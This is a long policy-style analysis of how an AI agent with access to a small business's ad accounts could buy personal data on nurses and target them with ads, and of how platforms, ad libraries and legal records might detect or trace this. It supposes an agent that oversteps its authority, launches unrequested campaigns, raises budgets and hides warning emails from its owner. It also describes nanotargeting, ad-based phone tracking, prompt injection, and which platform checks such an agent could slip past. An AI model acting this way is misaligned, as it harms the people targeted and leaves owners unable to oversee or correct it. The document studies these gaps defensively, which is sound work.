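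Some data sellers market directly to AI agents. Explorium offers business contact data to agents through Amazon's online marketplace, though the customer needs an access key. PayPerQ advertises a search of more than 800 million professional profiles, with setup in about two minutes and no sales call. A service listed on Glama, a directory of tools for AI agents, offers to expand an email address or name into a fuller profile. It takes payment through x402, the stablecoin protocol, and advertises "no signup, no API key".

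If that listing works as described, an agent acting alone could buy a profile without answering any questions. But these are vendors' descriptions of their own services, and none documents a specific purchase by an agent. Xpay, which sells payment tools for agents, based its assessments on the sellers' public pages. It is unknown how much personal data agents already buy, or whether any have bought it without their operators' knowledge.

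To buy a larger or more personal file, the agent would probably have to deal with sales staff. It could handle emails easily, and voice software can now hold a phone conversation. Broker 5's objections would be harder to overcome, because an agent acting alone could put up a website but would still need a registered organisation. It could instead switch to a broker that asks for less, as the Duke researchers did.

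The garden centre is a real company with a website, a tax number and a billing address, so its agent could answer most of the questions that the 12 brokers asked. A salesperson might wonder why a garden centre wanted a list of nurses, but shops often buy mailing lists, and a discount for hospital staff would be a believable reason.

The owner is more likely to notice this purchase than an unwanted ad campaign, because a first payment to a data seller would stand out on the card statement, but by then the agent would already have the file.

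Consumer reports are better protected, because the seller has to vet a new customer before granting access. But an employer that has passed may be able to order many reports by certifying a purpose each time. If the garden centre ran background checks on its job applicants, the agent could use the same account to order a report on a nurse who had never applied. An audit like the ones the FTC required of ChoicePoint could catch this by checking for the nurse's written permission.

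## Limits on targeting and access to open ad exchanges

An advertiser with an account, an approved ad and a working card still can't choose its audience freely. Large platforms set minimum audience sizes, block targeting by some sensitive categories and restrict which advertisers can target people on an uploaded list. Open ad exchanges, which auction ad space on many companies' websites and apps, rely more on contracts between businesses.

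### Uploading a list of people

Suppose the garden centre's agent has bought a broker's file on 350 nurses and wants to turn it into a custom audience. Google's *Customer Match policy* lets an account target an uploaded list only if the account has 90 days of history, more than $50,000 in lifetime spending, and a good record of payment and compliance. Smaller accounts can still use lists to exclude people or observe how they respond. According to Search Engine Land, Google's automated bidding also uses those lists as a signal, so they may have some influence on who sees an ad.

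A garden centre that spends $1,000 a month would take more than four years to reach $50,000. The rule is an even bigger obstacle for an agent acting alone. The used Google accounts sold on Telegram for about $270 had only $1,000 to $2,000 in past spending, so buying one would still leave the agent far short of $50,000.

Google also requires advertisers to have collected the data directly from their own customers, which rules out a broker's file. But a list of email addresses doesn't show where it came from, so Google relies on advertisers' honesty and its right to review their compliance. Google generally doesn't allow ads aimed at an uploaded list to collect personally identifiable information, so the questionnaire would break that rule if it asked nurses for their names.

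The list must also meet a minimum size, which Google's *About your data segment compatibility* sets at 100 users active in the past 30 days. The other figures below come from marketing firms' help pages: Alves (2024), in *Edit audience settings*, *What is the minimum audience upload limit?* and Seonio.

| Platform | Smallest usable list | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 100 active users | 90 days of history and more than $50,000 spent |
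| Meta | 100 accounts | New ad accounts may have to wait a few weeks |
| X | 100 matched users | |
| LinkedIn | 300 people | |
| TikTok | 1,000 matched users | |

Meta may also fail to process an upload if the ad account doesn't belong to a business account, according to Meta's *Custom Audiences*.

Google would have to match at least 100 of the 350 nurses (29%) to active users before the agent could use the list. This minimum gives individuals some protection, but it does little to protect the staff of a large hospital, because there are enough of them to meet it.

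Platforms also restrict targeting by sensitive traits. Google bars advertisers from using sensitive interest categories, and in 2022 Meta removed many targeting options related to health, religion, politics and sexual orientation. Advertisers can get around these restrictions by uploading a list of people they have already selected by a trait such as religion.

### Ads for an audience of one

Researchers have shown that an ad can reach a single person without an uploaded list. In *Formulation and Evidence of Facebook Nanotargeting with non-PII*, González-Cabañas and colleagues (2021) estimated how many Facebook-assigned interests are enough to single out a user. They added a user's interests to an audience one at a time and recorded how its estimated size shrank. Facebook's tool reported no figure below 20, so they fitted a curve and extended it down to one.

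They found that a person's four rarest interests would identify them among 1.5 billion users with 90% probability, while it took 22 interests picked at random. An outsider is unlikely to know someone's rarest interests but might guess a few dozen of the hundreds that Facebook typically assigns.

The researchers then ran 21 worldwide campaigns, each aimed at one of three team members and using 5 to 22 random interests. Nine campaigns reached only the intended person. All six campaigns with 20 or 22 interests did so, but none of the nine with fewer than 12 did. The nine successful campaigns cost €0.12 in total, and Facebook charged nothing for three of them. A spending limit or a higher auction price would therefore do little to stop such a campaign.

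Facebook warned the researchers that one audience was too narrow, but the warning disappeared after they replaced one interest. Facebook closed their account without giving a reason a few days after the experiment. The researchers had also used the account for other intensive studies, so they couldn't tell whether the experiment's campaigns had led to the closure.

Minimum list sizes hadn't stopped advertisers from targeting very small audiences either. Facebook counted the people on a custom audience list, not those who could receive the ad, and several people had exploited the difference. During Britain's 2017 election campaign, Labour officials reportedly spent £5,000 on ads that only party leader Jeremy Corbyn, his associates and a few friendly journalists would see. Corbyn believed the party was running the national campaign he had asked for.

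González-Cabañas and colleagues recommended allowing fewer than nine interests per audience and requiring at least 1,000 active users. Google's current minimum counts only active users, but the company lowered it for customer lists from 1,000 to 100 in 2024. Google also bans combining a list with other criteria, such as location, to reach a very small group. Meta removed sensitive interests, including some of the most revealing ones, but this doesn't set a minimum size for every audience.

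LinkedIn profiles present a similar risk. *Analysis and implementation of nanotargeting on LinkedIn based on publicly available non-PII* (2023) estimates that a location and five professional skills have a 75% probability of identifying one user among about 970 million. Members often publish both, so an agent trying to target one person might not need to buy any data about them.

### Using ads to follow a phone

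Buyers can also use ads to collect information about the people who see them. In 2017, Paul Vines, Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno bought ads to track a phone's location. According to their University of Washington paper, *ADINT*, a website and a budget of $1,000 or less were enough to access a variety of ad services.

The researchers already knew the phone's mobile advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognise a device. They set up a grid of ads, each aimed at that phone in a different place. When the network reported that it had shown one of the ads, they knew where the phone was to within about 8 metres. They also learned which app the person was using. The person had to use an app with ads and stay in one place for about five minutes, but didn't have to click on anything.

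Ad review would probably have found nothing wrong, because the ads themselves could be harmless. The researchers advised networks to vet buyers more carefully, show each targeted ad to a minimum number of people and report less detail about where it appeared.

Some of this has become harder. Since 2021, Apple has required apps to ask permission before they track people across other companies' apps, and many iPhones no longer share an advertising identifier. Google's minimum list size should also prevent an advertiser from targeting a single uploaded identifier. But Vines and his colleagues didn't name the network they used, so outsiders can't check whether that network still allows such targeting.

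### What an auction reveals

Many apps and websites sell their ad space through real-time bidding. When someone opens a weather app, for example, the app asks an exchange to fill an ad space. The exchange sends a bid request describing the space and the person's phone to every connected demand-side platform, the software that bids for advertisers. In one example from the industry's technical standard, bidders have 120 milliseconds to reply. The exchange then picks a winner, and the app shows the winner's ad.

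According to *Explaining bidstream* (Rijo, 2026), the standard allows a bid request to include the app's name, the phone's model, internet address and advertising identifier, and the phone's latitude and longitude with an estimate of their accuracy. The request may also carry codes that other companies use to recognise the nurse. Exchanges differ in how much of this they send, and privacy settings can remove some of it.

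The request doesn't normally include her name, but some data brokers sell services that match advertising identifiers to names and addresses.

Bidders need this information to decide what the ad space is worth, so losing bidders receive it too. The exchange can't retrieve it afterwards. Exchanges filled fewer than two in every 1,000 requests with an ad in May 2026, according to findings from the analytics firm DataBeat reported by Rijo. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, estimated in 2022 that auctions shared data about the average American internet user 747 times a day. Google alone allowed 4,698 companies to receive data about people in the US.

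Google's rules for buyers forbid losing bidders from building profiles with this data or combining it with other data. But the FTC noted that experts see few, if any, technical controls to stop losing bidders from keeping what they receive. Britain's privacy regulator had already questioned in 2019 whether contracts could adequately control what recipients did with the data.

### Mobilewalla

The data broker Mobilewalla placed bids on ad exchanges for advertising clients. The FTC's *Mobilewalla Complaint* alleges that the company kept the information in bid requests even when it lost the auction, although the exchanges' terms prohibited this. Mobilewalla estimated that about 60% of its consumer data from January 2018 to June 2020 came from auctions. The FTC alleged that it collected more than 500 million advertising identifiers paired with precise locations over that period.

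Mobilewalla used the data in one way that was very close to what the garden centre's agent wants. It drew virtual boundaries around certain healthcare centres and employees' homes so that a client could "poach these nurses from these centers to a competitor." It also experimented with following union organisers from a workplace. According to the complaint, the company continued to obtain location data until news outlets exposed its practices in 2022.

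In a case it settled with Mobilewalla, the FTC alleged for the first time that collecting data from ad auctions for purposes other than taking part in them was unfair. The order bars the company from collecting or keeping auction data for those other purposes. It lasts 20 years, with some exceptions, according to the FTC's *Mobilewalla, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2024). The order doesn't bind other bidders, and an exchange would still struggle to tell whether a losing bidder had deleted its copy of the data.

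Sending less data avoids that problem. EPIC's *In re Google's RTB Practices* (2025), a complaint to the FTC from two privacy groups, called for an urgent investigation of Google's auctions on national security grounds. A settlement in a separate lawsuit, which a US judge approved in March 2026, requires Google to offer its users a privacy control, according to PPC Land's *Judge approves Google RTB settlement forcing new user privacy control* (2026). The control removes advertising identifiers and internet addresses from Google's bid requests, according to MediaPost's *Google RTB Settlement Gains Final Approval*.

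The control went live on April 24, according to *Google Privacy Settlement Gives Users New Data Control* (Hughes, 2026). Users have to find it and switch it on, which is partly why the judge considered the settlement "adequate, but by no means excellent," according to *Federal judge approves Google RTB privacy settlement* (Captain Compliance, 2026). The control covers only Google's auctions, so the weather app could still send the nurse's details through another exchange.

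### Getting access to the auctions

Advertisers usually reach exchanges through a demand-side platform. Google's platform, Display & Video 360, works through partner accounts and charges a percentage of ad spending that varies by contract, according to Google's *Partners in Display & Video 360*. The agency AccuraCast says Google doesn't publish its prices. Fraud Blocker, which sells software to prevent ad fraud, puts the minimum at around $50,000 a month, or 167 times the agent's $300 budget.

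The identity check on Display & Video 360 seems less demanding than the spending requirement. In 2024, Google verified only the advertisers it selected. They had 30 days to start verification and another 30 to finish before Google paused their accounts, so they could keep running ads for up to 60 days without completing it.

Smaller platforms may accept much smaller customers, as Vines and his colleagues found in 2017. But an ordinary customer sees reports about its own ads, not the whole flow of bid requests. A company that wants to receive bid requests directly, as Mobilewalla did, has to run its own bidding system and make agreements with exchanges. An agent acting alone would need servers that could handle the traffic and a company to sign the agreements for it. Buying the data from a broker would probably be easier.

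An exchange may know little about an advertiser even if it knows the advertiser's demand-side platform well. On Microsoft's exchange, a bidder can register a new buyer by including a new identification code in a bid, according to Microsoft's *Seat Service*. The code doesn't show whether the bidder has checked who that buyer is.

The industry has had standards for naming buyers since 2021. A file called buyers.json lists a platform's customers, while the DemandChain Object, a record attached to each bid, lists everyone involved in paying for the ad. They were meant to stop advertisers who spread malware from reappearing on another platform after a ban.

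Few companies have adopted buyers.json and the DemandChain Object, two standards for identifying ad buyers, according to PPC Land's *DemandChain Object*. Buyers can mark their names as confidential in the buyers.json file, and no cryptographic signature protects the DemandChain Object record from forgery. By comparison, almost 73% of the European news publishers in a 2025 survey had published ads.txt, a file that names their authorised sellers, according to PPC Land's *European publishers show 73% adoption of supply chain transparency standards* (2025).

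Bozinny (2024), in *Fostering Programmatic Transparency Through Buyers.json and DemandChain Object Adoption*, attributes the difference to commercial incentives. Buyers have less reason to cooperate because money flows from them to sellers, and advertisers worry about exposing their business relationships. Bozinny works for PubMatic, an exchange that supports the standards.

### Closed platforms and open exchanges compared

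| Way of buying | Check on identity | Money needed | What the buyer can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ads | Google plans to verify every advertiser | Small sums, but over $50,000 to target a list | Campaign results |
| Google's demand-side platform | Selected advertisers only, as of 2024 | About $50,000 a month, by one estimate | Where its ads ran |
| The network tested in 2017 | Little enough that the researchers called for more | $1,000 or less | The app, time and place of each ad shown |
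| Bidding directly on an exchange | Depends on the exchange's contract | Enough to run a bidding system | The contents of every bid request it receives |

Google's ordinary ad platform has the strongest identity check of these. Google also holds the account, the audience and the ad, so it can compare them and close the account. On an open exchange, the demand-side platform can identify its customer, the exchange can identify the platform, and the app's owner may see only the finished ad. If one platform bans a buyer, the others may never learn of the ban.

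For an agent with $300, the large demand-side platforms' minimum spending requirements are probably a bigger barrier than their identity checks. An agent working for an advertising agency that already has access would not face that barrier. It could add a small campaign of its own to a client's much larger budget, and its bids would appear to the exchange to come from a customer it already trusted.

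## Tools that let software create and buy ads

An agent with access to someone's ad account no longer has to click through web pages designed for people. Since October 2025, most of the large ad platforms have released connections that let outside AI agents read campaign results, and several also let agents create and launch ads. By then, the platforms had automated many of the decisions that advertisers used to make.

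### From bids to whole campaigns

Platforms automated bidding first. Instead of setting a price for each click, an advertiser could set a goal, such as sales at no more than $20 each, and let software bid in every auction. Software later took over placement, such as choosing whether to show an ad on a search page or before a video. With Google's Performance Max and Meta's Advantage+, the advertiser supplies a goal, a budget, and some text and pictures, and the platform finds the audience, divides up the budget and can make new versions of the ad.

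The table shows who might make the main decisions in a campaign for the garden centre. The 2015 entries are for an owner who did everything by hand, though automated bidding already existed.

| Decision | 2015, by hand | 2026, with the platform's automation | 2026, with an outside agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Owner | Owner | Owner |
| Budget | Owner | Owner | Agent, within any limit the owner sets |
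| Audience | Owner | Platform | Agent or platform |
| Placement | Owner | Platform | Platform |
| Bids | Owner | Platform | Platform |
| Text and pictures | Owner | Owner, with AI changes | Agent |
| Launch | Owner | Owner | Agent, if the owner allows it |
| Human decisions | 7 | 4 | 1 |

With an outside agent, the owner may decide only what the campaign is for. An agent misusing the account would decide that too.

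Making these decisions by hand forced the owner to look at the campaign. An owner who picked the audience from a menu would know that the shop was advertising to hospital nurses, while one who let software choose would have to check.

Automation also makes a strange ad less suspicious. The clothing brand Snag Tights noticed odd changes to its ads on Meta and eventually told customers that it hadn't made any with a "strange AI sheen". Its chief executive said Meta's AI tools had altered the ads without the company's knowledge, according to Marketing Brew's *Meta's AI push has made its way into ad creative* (2026). Meta says advertisers can opt out of these tests at any time. If the garden centre's owner found an unfamiliar ad in the account, they might reasonably blame Meta's tools instead of their own agent.

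Meta expects advertisers to check what its AI produces. After Meta ran an ad for the outdoor brand REI showing a bicycle with two handlebars, a spokesperson pointed to terms that make checking AI output the advertiser's responsibility, according to AdExchanger's *Meta's Slop Problem*. New terms that took effect on October 30, 2026 make advertisers solely responsible for changes that Meta's AI makes to their ads (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*). If an agent runs the account, that agent may be the only one reviewing the ads.

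### What Meta's connection allows

Most of the new connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from late 2024 for linking AI assistants to outside tools. An ad platform runs or publishes a "server" that offers tools that each perform one action, such as creating a campaign. Any assistant that supports MCP can use these tools once a person has authorised it. Google, Meta, Amazon, TikTok, Microsoft, Snapchat and X all have official servers, according to *MCP Connectors for Ad Platforms* (Bhavin M., 2026).

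Meta opened its ads MCP server for public testing in April 2026. In July it let any developer with a registered Meta app connect their own AI software (Levitan and Patel, 2026, *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers*). Developers who manage other businesses' data, such as agencies, must first submit their app for review, but those who manage only their own ads can skip this step.

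An agent using the server can create campaigns, choose targeting and set budgets, according to Meta's *Ad creation and management*. It can also create a custom audience by uploading hashed (scrambled) personal data. The garden centre's agent could upload a purchased list of nurses and advertise to them through a single connection, if the list met Meta's minimum size.

New campaigns and ads start paused. The AI client (the program the agent runs in, such as ChatGPT) prompts for confirmation before activating them. But the agent has a tool for activating them, and the prompt comes from the client, not from Meta's server, so a developer who built their own client could presumably leave it out. In April Meta also released a command-line tool for developers and agents, and campaigns created with it start paused too, according to Meta's *Introducing ads CLI* (2026).

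Owners can get firmer protection from rules that Meta applies to an ad account. Levitan and Patel explain that these rules can limit an agent to reading data or require approval for its actions. Such a rule should hold whatever program the agent runs in. If the owner had set one up, it would probably have stopped the nurses' campaign or at least brought it to the owner's attention.

The pause doesn't protect campaigns that are already live. If an agent changes a running ad's text, picture, link or targeting, Meta reviews the ad again, and an ad that wasn't paused counts as active when it leaves review, according to Meta's *Best Practices*. Budget changes don't affect an ad's review status, so the agent could raise the tulip campaign's budget from $300 to $3,000 without triggering another review.

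Elevarus, a marketing agency, advises clients to set a spending limit on the ad account before connecting an agent, because "the only guardrails the model can't argue with are platform-enforced". A limit of $1,000 a month would stop a $3,000 mistake but still allow a $300 campaign aimed at nurses.

The owner can also check what the agent has done. Ads Manager, Meta's website for running campaigns, keeps a history of changes to the account, which agents can also read through the server, according to Meta's *Ads MCP Server*. The nurses' campaign should appear in that history, but an owner who uses an agent to avoid opening Ads Manager may not see it for weeks.

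### Other platforms' connections

Platforms disagree about how much an agent should be able to do on its own.

| Platform | How an agent gets access | What it can change | Human step before new ads run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | A user signs in or supplies a token | Campaigns, budgets, ads and custom audiences | The AI client asks for confirmation |
| Amazon | Through a partner that already has software credentials | Campaigns and account settings; it can also create accounts | Review and approval, at least for one common type of campaign |
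| TikTok | A user signs in, and renews this every 30 days | Campaigns, bids, budgets and audiences | None needed |
| X | A user signs in or supplies a token | Campaigns, targeting and ad posts | Campaigns start paused, but the agent has a tool to activate them |
| Google | A user signs in or supplies credentials | Text, images, videos and labels | Agents can't create campaigns |
| Snapchat | An administrator approves the agent, then each user authorises it | Nothing, with self-service access | Agents can't create campaigns |

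TikTok is the most permissive, offering around 400 tools without requiring a developer credential. At the launch in May 2026, one of its executives said that advertisers' AI systems could "plan, launch and optimize campaigns without manual intervention", according to Digiday's *TikTok launches MCP server to let AI agents run campaigns*. Authorisation expires after 30 days, according to MCP Playground Online's *TikTok for Business — MCP Server*, and renewing it may be the only regular step that requires a person. A $300 campaign could easily start and finish between renewals.

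Amazon is more selective about who can connect to its Ads MCP Server. When the server entered public testing in February 2026, only advertising partners with active credentials could use it (Despins, 2026, *Introducing the Amazon Ads MCP Server*). A connected agent can perform many tasks, including reading billing data. One tool builds a campaign from a single prompt and leaves it ready for a person to approve.

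Snap requires an organisation's administrator to approve each agent separately. This prevents employees from connecting an unfamiliar agent on their own, but it offers little protection at a shop where the owner is the administrator.

Google has been the most cautious of the platforms that allow any changes. Its server could only read data until November 2, 2026, when Google added four tools that let agents create parts of ads (such as text and images), upload videos to YouTube and manage labels. Agents still can't change campaigns, budgets, bids or keywords (Rijo, 2026, *Google Ads MCP server gains 4 write tools, still can't change budgets*). The agent must propose each change and then confirm it. If it can complete both steps itself, this guards against accidents more than misuse.

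Google released the new tools without announcing them and turned them on by default, while its official guide still described the server as read-only. An agency that had approved the connection on that basis could install the latest version and unknowingly let its agents make changes.

Google's limits apply only to its own server. Other companies sell less restrictive connectors that let agents pause ads and make other changes in Google accounts, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Happens To PPC When You Stop Managing Google Ads*, whose author runs one of these companies.

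### Inherited identity

An agent using any of these connections acts under the identity of whoever authorised it. It does not have to prove its own identity the way a person does in advertiser verification.

Suppose the garden centre's owner completed Meta's identity check last year. To connect an agent, the owner adds Meta's server to their AI program. As Meta's *Get started* describes, they then sign in on a Facebook login page and approve a list of permissions. Meta issues a token, a string of characters that the program attaches to every request. When the agent asks to create a campaign, Meta can use the token to find the owner's account and check whether the owner is allowed to create one. If so, the campaign belongs to the garden centre.

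Google's and X's connections follow the same principle. When the server is hosted online, Google runs each request "strictly under the authenticated caller's OAuth identity". OAuth is the sign-in system that issues the tokens. X gives an agent access only to the ad accounts its user can reach. X's tokens expire after about two hours, but the software can renew them without the user signing in again.

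The token shows that a verified person let this software use the account. It doesn't show who chose the audience or wrote the message, or whether the owner wanted a campaign. The request to advertise to nurses carries the same token as the request to advertise tulips. If the owner has also completed political-ad authorisation, that may cover the agent's ads too.

Another company holds the missing information. The owner gave the agent its instructions in ChatGPT or a similar program, so the AI company may have a record that the owner asked only for a spring plant sale, while Meta sees only the finished request. With card payments, the bank and the platform likewise each hold part of the evidence.

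Someone else could also misuse the owner's identity through the agent. Meta warns that web pages and documents can contain hidden instructions that trick an agent into misusing its permissions, an attack known as prompt injection. The attacker could in theory publish a message under the garden centre's verified name without having its password. Meta advises users not to let an agent make changes if it also processes untrusted material. This advice is hard to follow in advertising, where an agent might read competitors' websites every day.

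An agent acting alone gains much less from these connections because it has no verified owner to authorise it. It would first have to rent or steal access to an account, and only after that would the connections help it run the account.

### Agents that buy from other agents

On the open web, the seller may also use an agent. The buyer's agent describes the audience it wants and its budget, and the seller's agent offers ad space and a price. The ad exchange PubMatic and the television company NBCUniversal have both taken part in trials of such buying. The industry is also developing shared protocols for communication between agents, and registries that list them.

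A registry could help a seller confirm which company runs an agent, and perhaps refuse unregistered agents. But an agency's agent might buy for dozens of clients, and its entry wouldn't show which client wanted a given ad or whether a person had approved it. Earlier standards for naming buyers on open exchanges were meant to identify the client, but few companies adopted them.

Agencies say that people remain in charge. Elizabeth Harden of WPP Media, part of one of the largest advertising groups, said on a panel that humans should be involved in every task. In *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control*, Brinsa (2026) asks whether agencies' software enforces this. The question is fair because an agent can ignore a company policy much more easily than it can do something the software gives it no permission to do.

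### Personal assistants that can spend

Consumer agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse can also spend money through accounts their users connect. They aren't built specifically for advertising, but a small business might give one access to its email, payment card and Facebook page.

Joe Thomas, who runs an epoxy countertop business in South Carolina, gave a Muse agent called Baby Mia access to parts of his company. The agent made promotional material and published videos with AI versions of Thomas and his wife. Soon after he connected it to his Facebook accounts, Meta suspended his business pages for about a week. Thomas believes Meta's systems mistook the agent for a hacker, and he is suing Meta for $75,000, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Own AI Agent Helps Businessman Sue Meta for $75,000*.

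If Thomas is right about the cause, Meta can detect when software starts operating an account but can't easily tell an agent the owner authorized from an intruder, even when the agent runs on Meta's own platform.

Baby Mia then sent more than 100 messages to officials, lawyers and journalists. Thomas said he had sent few, if any, of them himself. He was happy with the result. But an owner who lets an agent do that much unsupervised would have trouble spotting a single unwanted purchase.

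Thomas also relied on AI to handle his email, which could undermine several safeguards against an agent acting on his behalf. A bank's spending alert, a platform's notice of a rejected ad or a question about an unusual campaign may all arrive by email. If the agent reads the owner's messages and chooses which ones to show him, he may not see warnings about the agent's own activity. The same agent could buy personal profiles from a self-service data seller and file the receipt without the owner seeing it.

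### What has gone wrong so far

Most of the reported failures involve mistakes. *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta's AI tools offered customers discounts even when advertisers had turned promotions off. Marketing Brew found that some advertisers' budgets had automatically gone to tests of AI-made ads they hadn't intended to fund. One agency said the AI features came back on after it disabled them.

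A Reddit user reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got their Meta ad account permanently banned after they let it make changes, and that they lost their campaigns and custom audiences. Bello (2026), in *Meta Ads MCP ban*, says the agent triggered Meta's fraud detection by sending requests too quickly and retrying after every error. Bello sells a competing connector and relies on one user's story. Meta says it is unlikely to ban an account simply for using its official server.

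No outside agent in these cases overspent or launched a campaign for reasons of its own. That is mildly reassuring, but most of the connections that let agents make changes are less than a year old. An owner who found an unwanted $300 campaign would also probably assume the agent had misunderstood an instruction, and might just delete the campaign.

The banned account suggests that platforms are better at detecting unusual speed than unusual purpose. According to Bello, Meta allows only four changes an hour to the budget of an ad set, a group of ads that share a budget and audience. An agent that changed budgets rapidly would soon reach that limit, but one that set up a single campaign for nurses and left it alone would stay well below it.

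### A channel the platform can watch

Official connections make it easier for an agent to run ads without human attention, but they also help the platform see which activity comes from agents. Meta asks agents to state their name and version in every request, and recommends that they also name the language model, according to its *llms.txt for developers.facebook.com*. An agent could omit these details or lie about them, but Meta would still know that the request came through a server built for AI agents.

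This could make misuse much easier to find. When the detector in the earlier example searched a million accounts for 20 misused by agents, only about one flag in 557 was correct. If only 50,000 accounts had connected an agent, and these included all 20 misused ones, the same detector could search just those accounts. It would catch 18 misused accounts and wrongly flag about 500, so about one flag in 29 would be correct. That is few enough flags for the platform to ask all 518 owners whether they had meant to run the campaign.

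The calculation assumes that the agent stays in the labelled channel. If it has the owner's password, it can use the ordinary website through a browser and look more like the owner. According to Bello, Meta doesn't allow software to pose as a person in this way, but it can enforce that rule only if it detects the software. One assistant can connect to Meta, Google and Amazon at once, so an agent could also spread a campaign across several platforms, and each company would see only its own part.

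How the owner grants access matters as much as anything the platform does later. An owner who signs in on Facebook's own page and approves a connection doesn't have to give the agent a password. If they approve only permission to read results, the agent can't use that connection to buy an ad. They can also revoke the agent's access without closing the account. Owners lose all of these protections if they paste the password into a chat window.

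## Tracing a buyer after the ad has run

Suppose the garden centre's agent has run its $300 campaign, and a week later a nurse shows the hospital's lawyer a screenshot of the questionnaire. The lawyer wants to know who is asking about the hospital's managers. Several companies each hold part of the answer, and most won't share it without a legal order.

### From the ad back to a person

A lawyer tracing the buyer can start with the platform's ad library, which may still show the ad and the advertiser's name. The platform also has records of the account that ran the ad, its administrators, and the devices and internet addresses they used. Its billing records contain a card or bank account number, and the bank knows which legal person holds that card or account.

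| Record | Who holds it | Who can get it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library entry and advertiser's name | Platform | Anyone | In the EU, a year after the ad last ran; in the US, often only while it runs |
| Account, administrators and devices | Platform | Investigators or a court, with a legal order | Mostly up to the platform |
| Card or bank account number | Platform and its payment processor | The same | Depends largely on accounting and tax rules |
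| Customer's identity | Bank | The same | In the US, five years after the account closes |
| The agent's instructions and actions | AI company, or the owner's computer | The owner, or investigators with a legal order | Depends on the company's policy and the owner's settings |

In the US, the Stored Communications Act lets government investigators use a subpoena to get a customer's name, address, login times, internet addresses and means of payment. They can also require the platform to preserve its records for 90 days while they prepare the subpoena, and can renew that requirement once. The hospital would usually have to file a lawsuit to demand the same information. A paid questionnaire isn't obviously a crime, so the police might never request the records.

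Devices and internet addresses may be less useful for tracing an agent than for tracing a person. A person's home connection leads to an internet provider and then to a household. The address of an agent running in a data centre leads to a cloud or AI company, which would have to work out which customer was using the agent.

The trail ends differently depending on how the agent got its account.

| | Agent following the owner's instructions | Agent misusing the owner's account | Agent acting alone with a rented account |
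|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the library | Garden centre | Garden centre | The reseller, or an invented name |
| Account holder | Owner | Owner | Reseller |
| Payment | Owner's card | Owner's card | Reseller's, after the agent pays it in cryptocurrency |
| Where the trail ends | The person who wanted the ad | A person who didn't know about it | A reseller with some messages and a wallet address |

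If the agent misused the account, the investigator has to look beyond the account's owner. The account's change history and the AI company's logs might show that the agent launched the campaign without being asked. Until then, the owner is in a similar position to a weather forecaster whose hacked Facebook page ran more than 300 misleading ads. The forecaster told ProPublica, "I had no idea that ads were being run until you reached out."

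### What ad libraries show

EU law requires large platforms to publish each ad's content and dates, who placed or paid for it, and some information about its targeting. US ad libraries are largely voluntary. Platforms began creating them in 2018, partly to avoid regulation, according to Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues.

Meta's US library removes ordinary ads once they stop running, so a lawyer at an American hospital would not find last weekend's questionnaire there. The screenshot would be the only public evidence, though Meta would still have its own records.

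The spending ranges that Meta publishes for political ads can show the scale of an operation. EU law doesn't require such ranges for ordinary ads. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified a group of scam advertisers that had spent $49 million on Facebook and Instagram, even though Meta requires political advertisers to complete an authorisation process.

Neither kind of library shows everything the advertiser knows about its audience. Meta's library shows targeting only by age, gender and location, according to *Analysis of the online advertising fraud ecosystem on Meta platforms* (Auer, Müller-Naendrup and Trell, 2025), a study for Austria's regulator. If the agent had uploaded a list of nurses, the entry might show only that the ad was for adults in one town. It also wouldn't show whether a person or an agent had set up the campaign.

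### False and missing entries

Advertisers can enter any text in the field that names the payer in Meta's ad library. Auer and colleagues found 11,712 ads for fake jobs that listed the payer as "1", and others that listed Facebook. A false name hides the buyer from the public, but the platform can still look up the card used to pay.

Location disclosures can be just as uninformative. In *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites*, Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues studied a network of Facebook pages that showed deepfaked political ads to Canadians during their 2025 election. Nearly 40% of the advertisers disclosed no location, and none said they were in Canada.

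Some ads are also hard to find. The Austrian researchers recorded almost 2,300 ads linked to one fake boutique, but a later search for its name returned nothing, even though the law requires platforms to keep ads for a year. Another ad appeared when they searched for the account's name but not for the ad's own words. They couldn't tell whether this was a technical fault or a deliberate restriction.

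X's ad library had more basic problems. It didn't show an ad's content, its topic or the legal entity that paid for it, and it was excessively slow, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025). The Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) also found that X didn't offer the library through an API, a software connection that researchers use to collect ads in bulk.

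The €120 million fine, imposed in December 2025, was the first under the Digital Services Act. It also covered X's paid "verified" checkmarks and its failure to give researchers access to public data. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) attributes €40 million to the data access failures, so the ad library accounted for only part of the other €80 million.

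X has appealed the fine and called the investigation "incomplete and superficial", according to TAG24's *Elon Musk's X appeals EU's 120-million-euro fine over alleged online content violations*. In September 2026 the US government asked the court to let it intervene on X's side, according to AFP's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026).

Despite the appeal, X has agreed to improve its library's search, speed and content and to add an API. The European Commission gave it six months from July 2026 (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). A board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient because of weaknesses in how X proposed to audit the changes. TikTok has made binding commitments to show full ads, including the web addresses they link to, and to update its library faster (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission accepts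 TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency*).

### How Meta cleaned its search results

In 2024, Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify all advertisers. It noticed that Japanese regulators were searching its ad library to judge how well it dealt with scams. Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were searching for, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. The aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", according to internal documents described in Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026).

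Within a few months, the staff went four days without finding a scam ad in these searches. A prominent Japanese legislator praised the decline, and Japan didn't introduce the verification rule. Meta then compiled lists of keywords that regulators in other countries might search for.

Meta also changed the library to show only active ads by default, which removed past scams from ordinary search results. Its systems began rechecking every ad that appeared in a new search. Managers proposed eventually removing keyword search, but Meta decided against it.

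Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said this wasn't misleading, since the company deleted the scam ads from its platforms as well as from the library. He argued that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platform.

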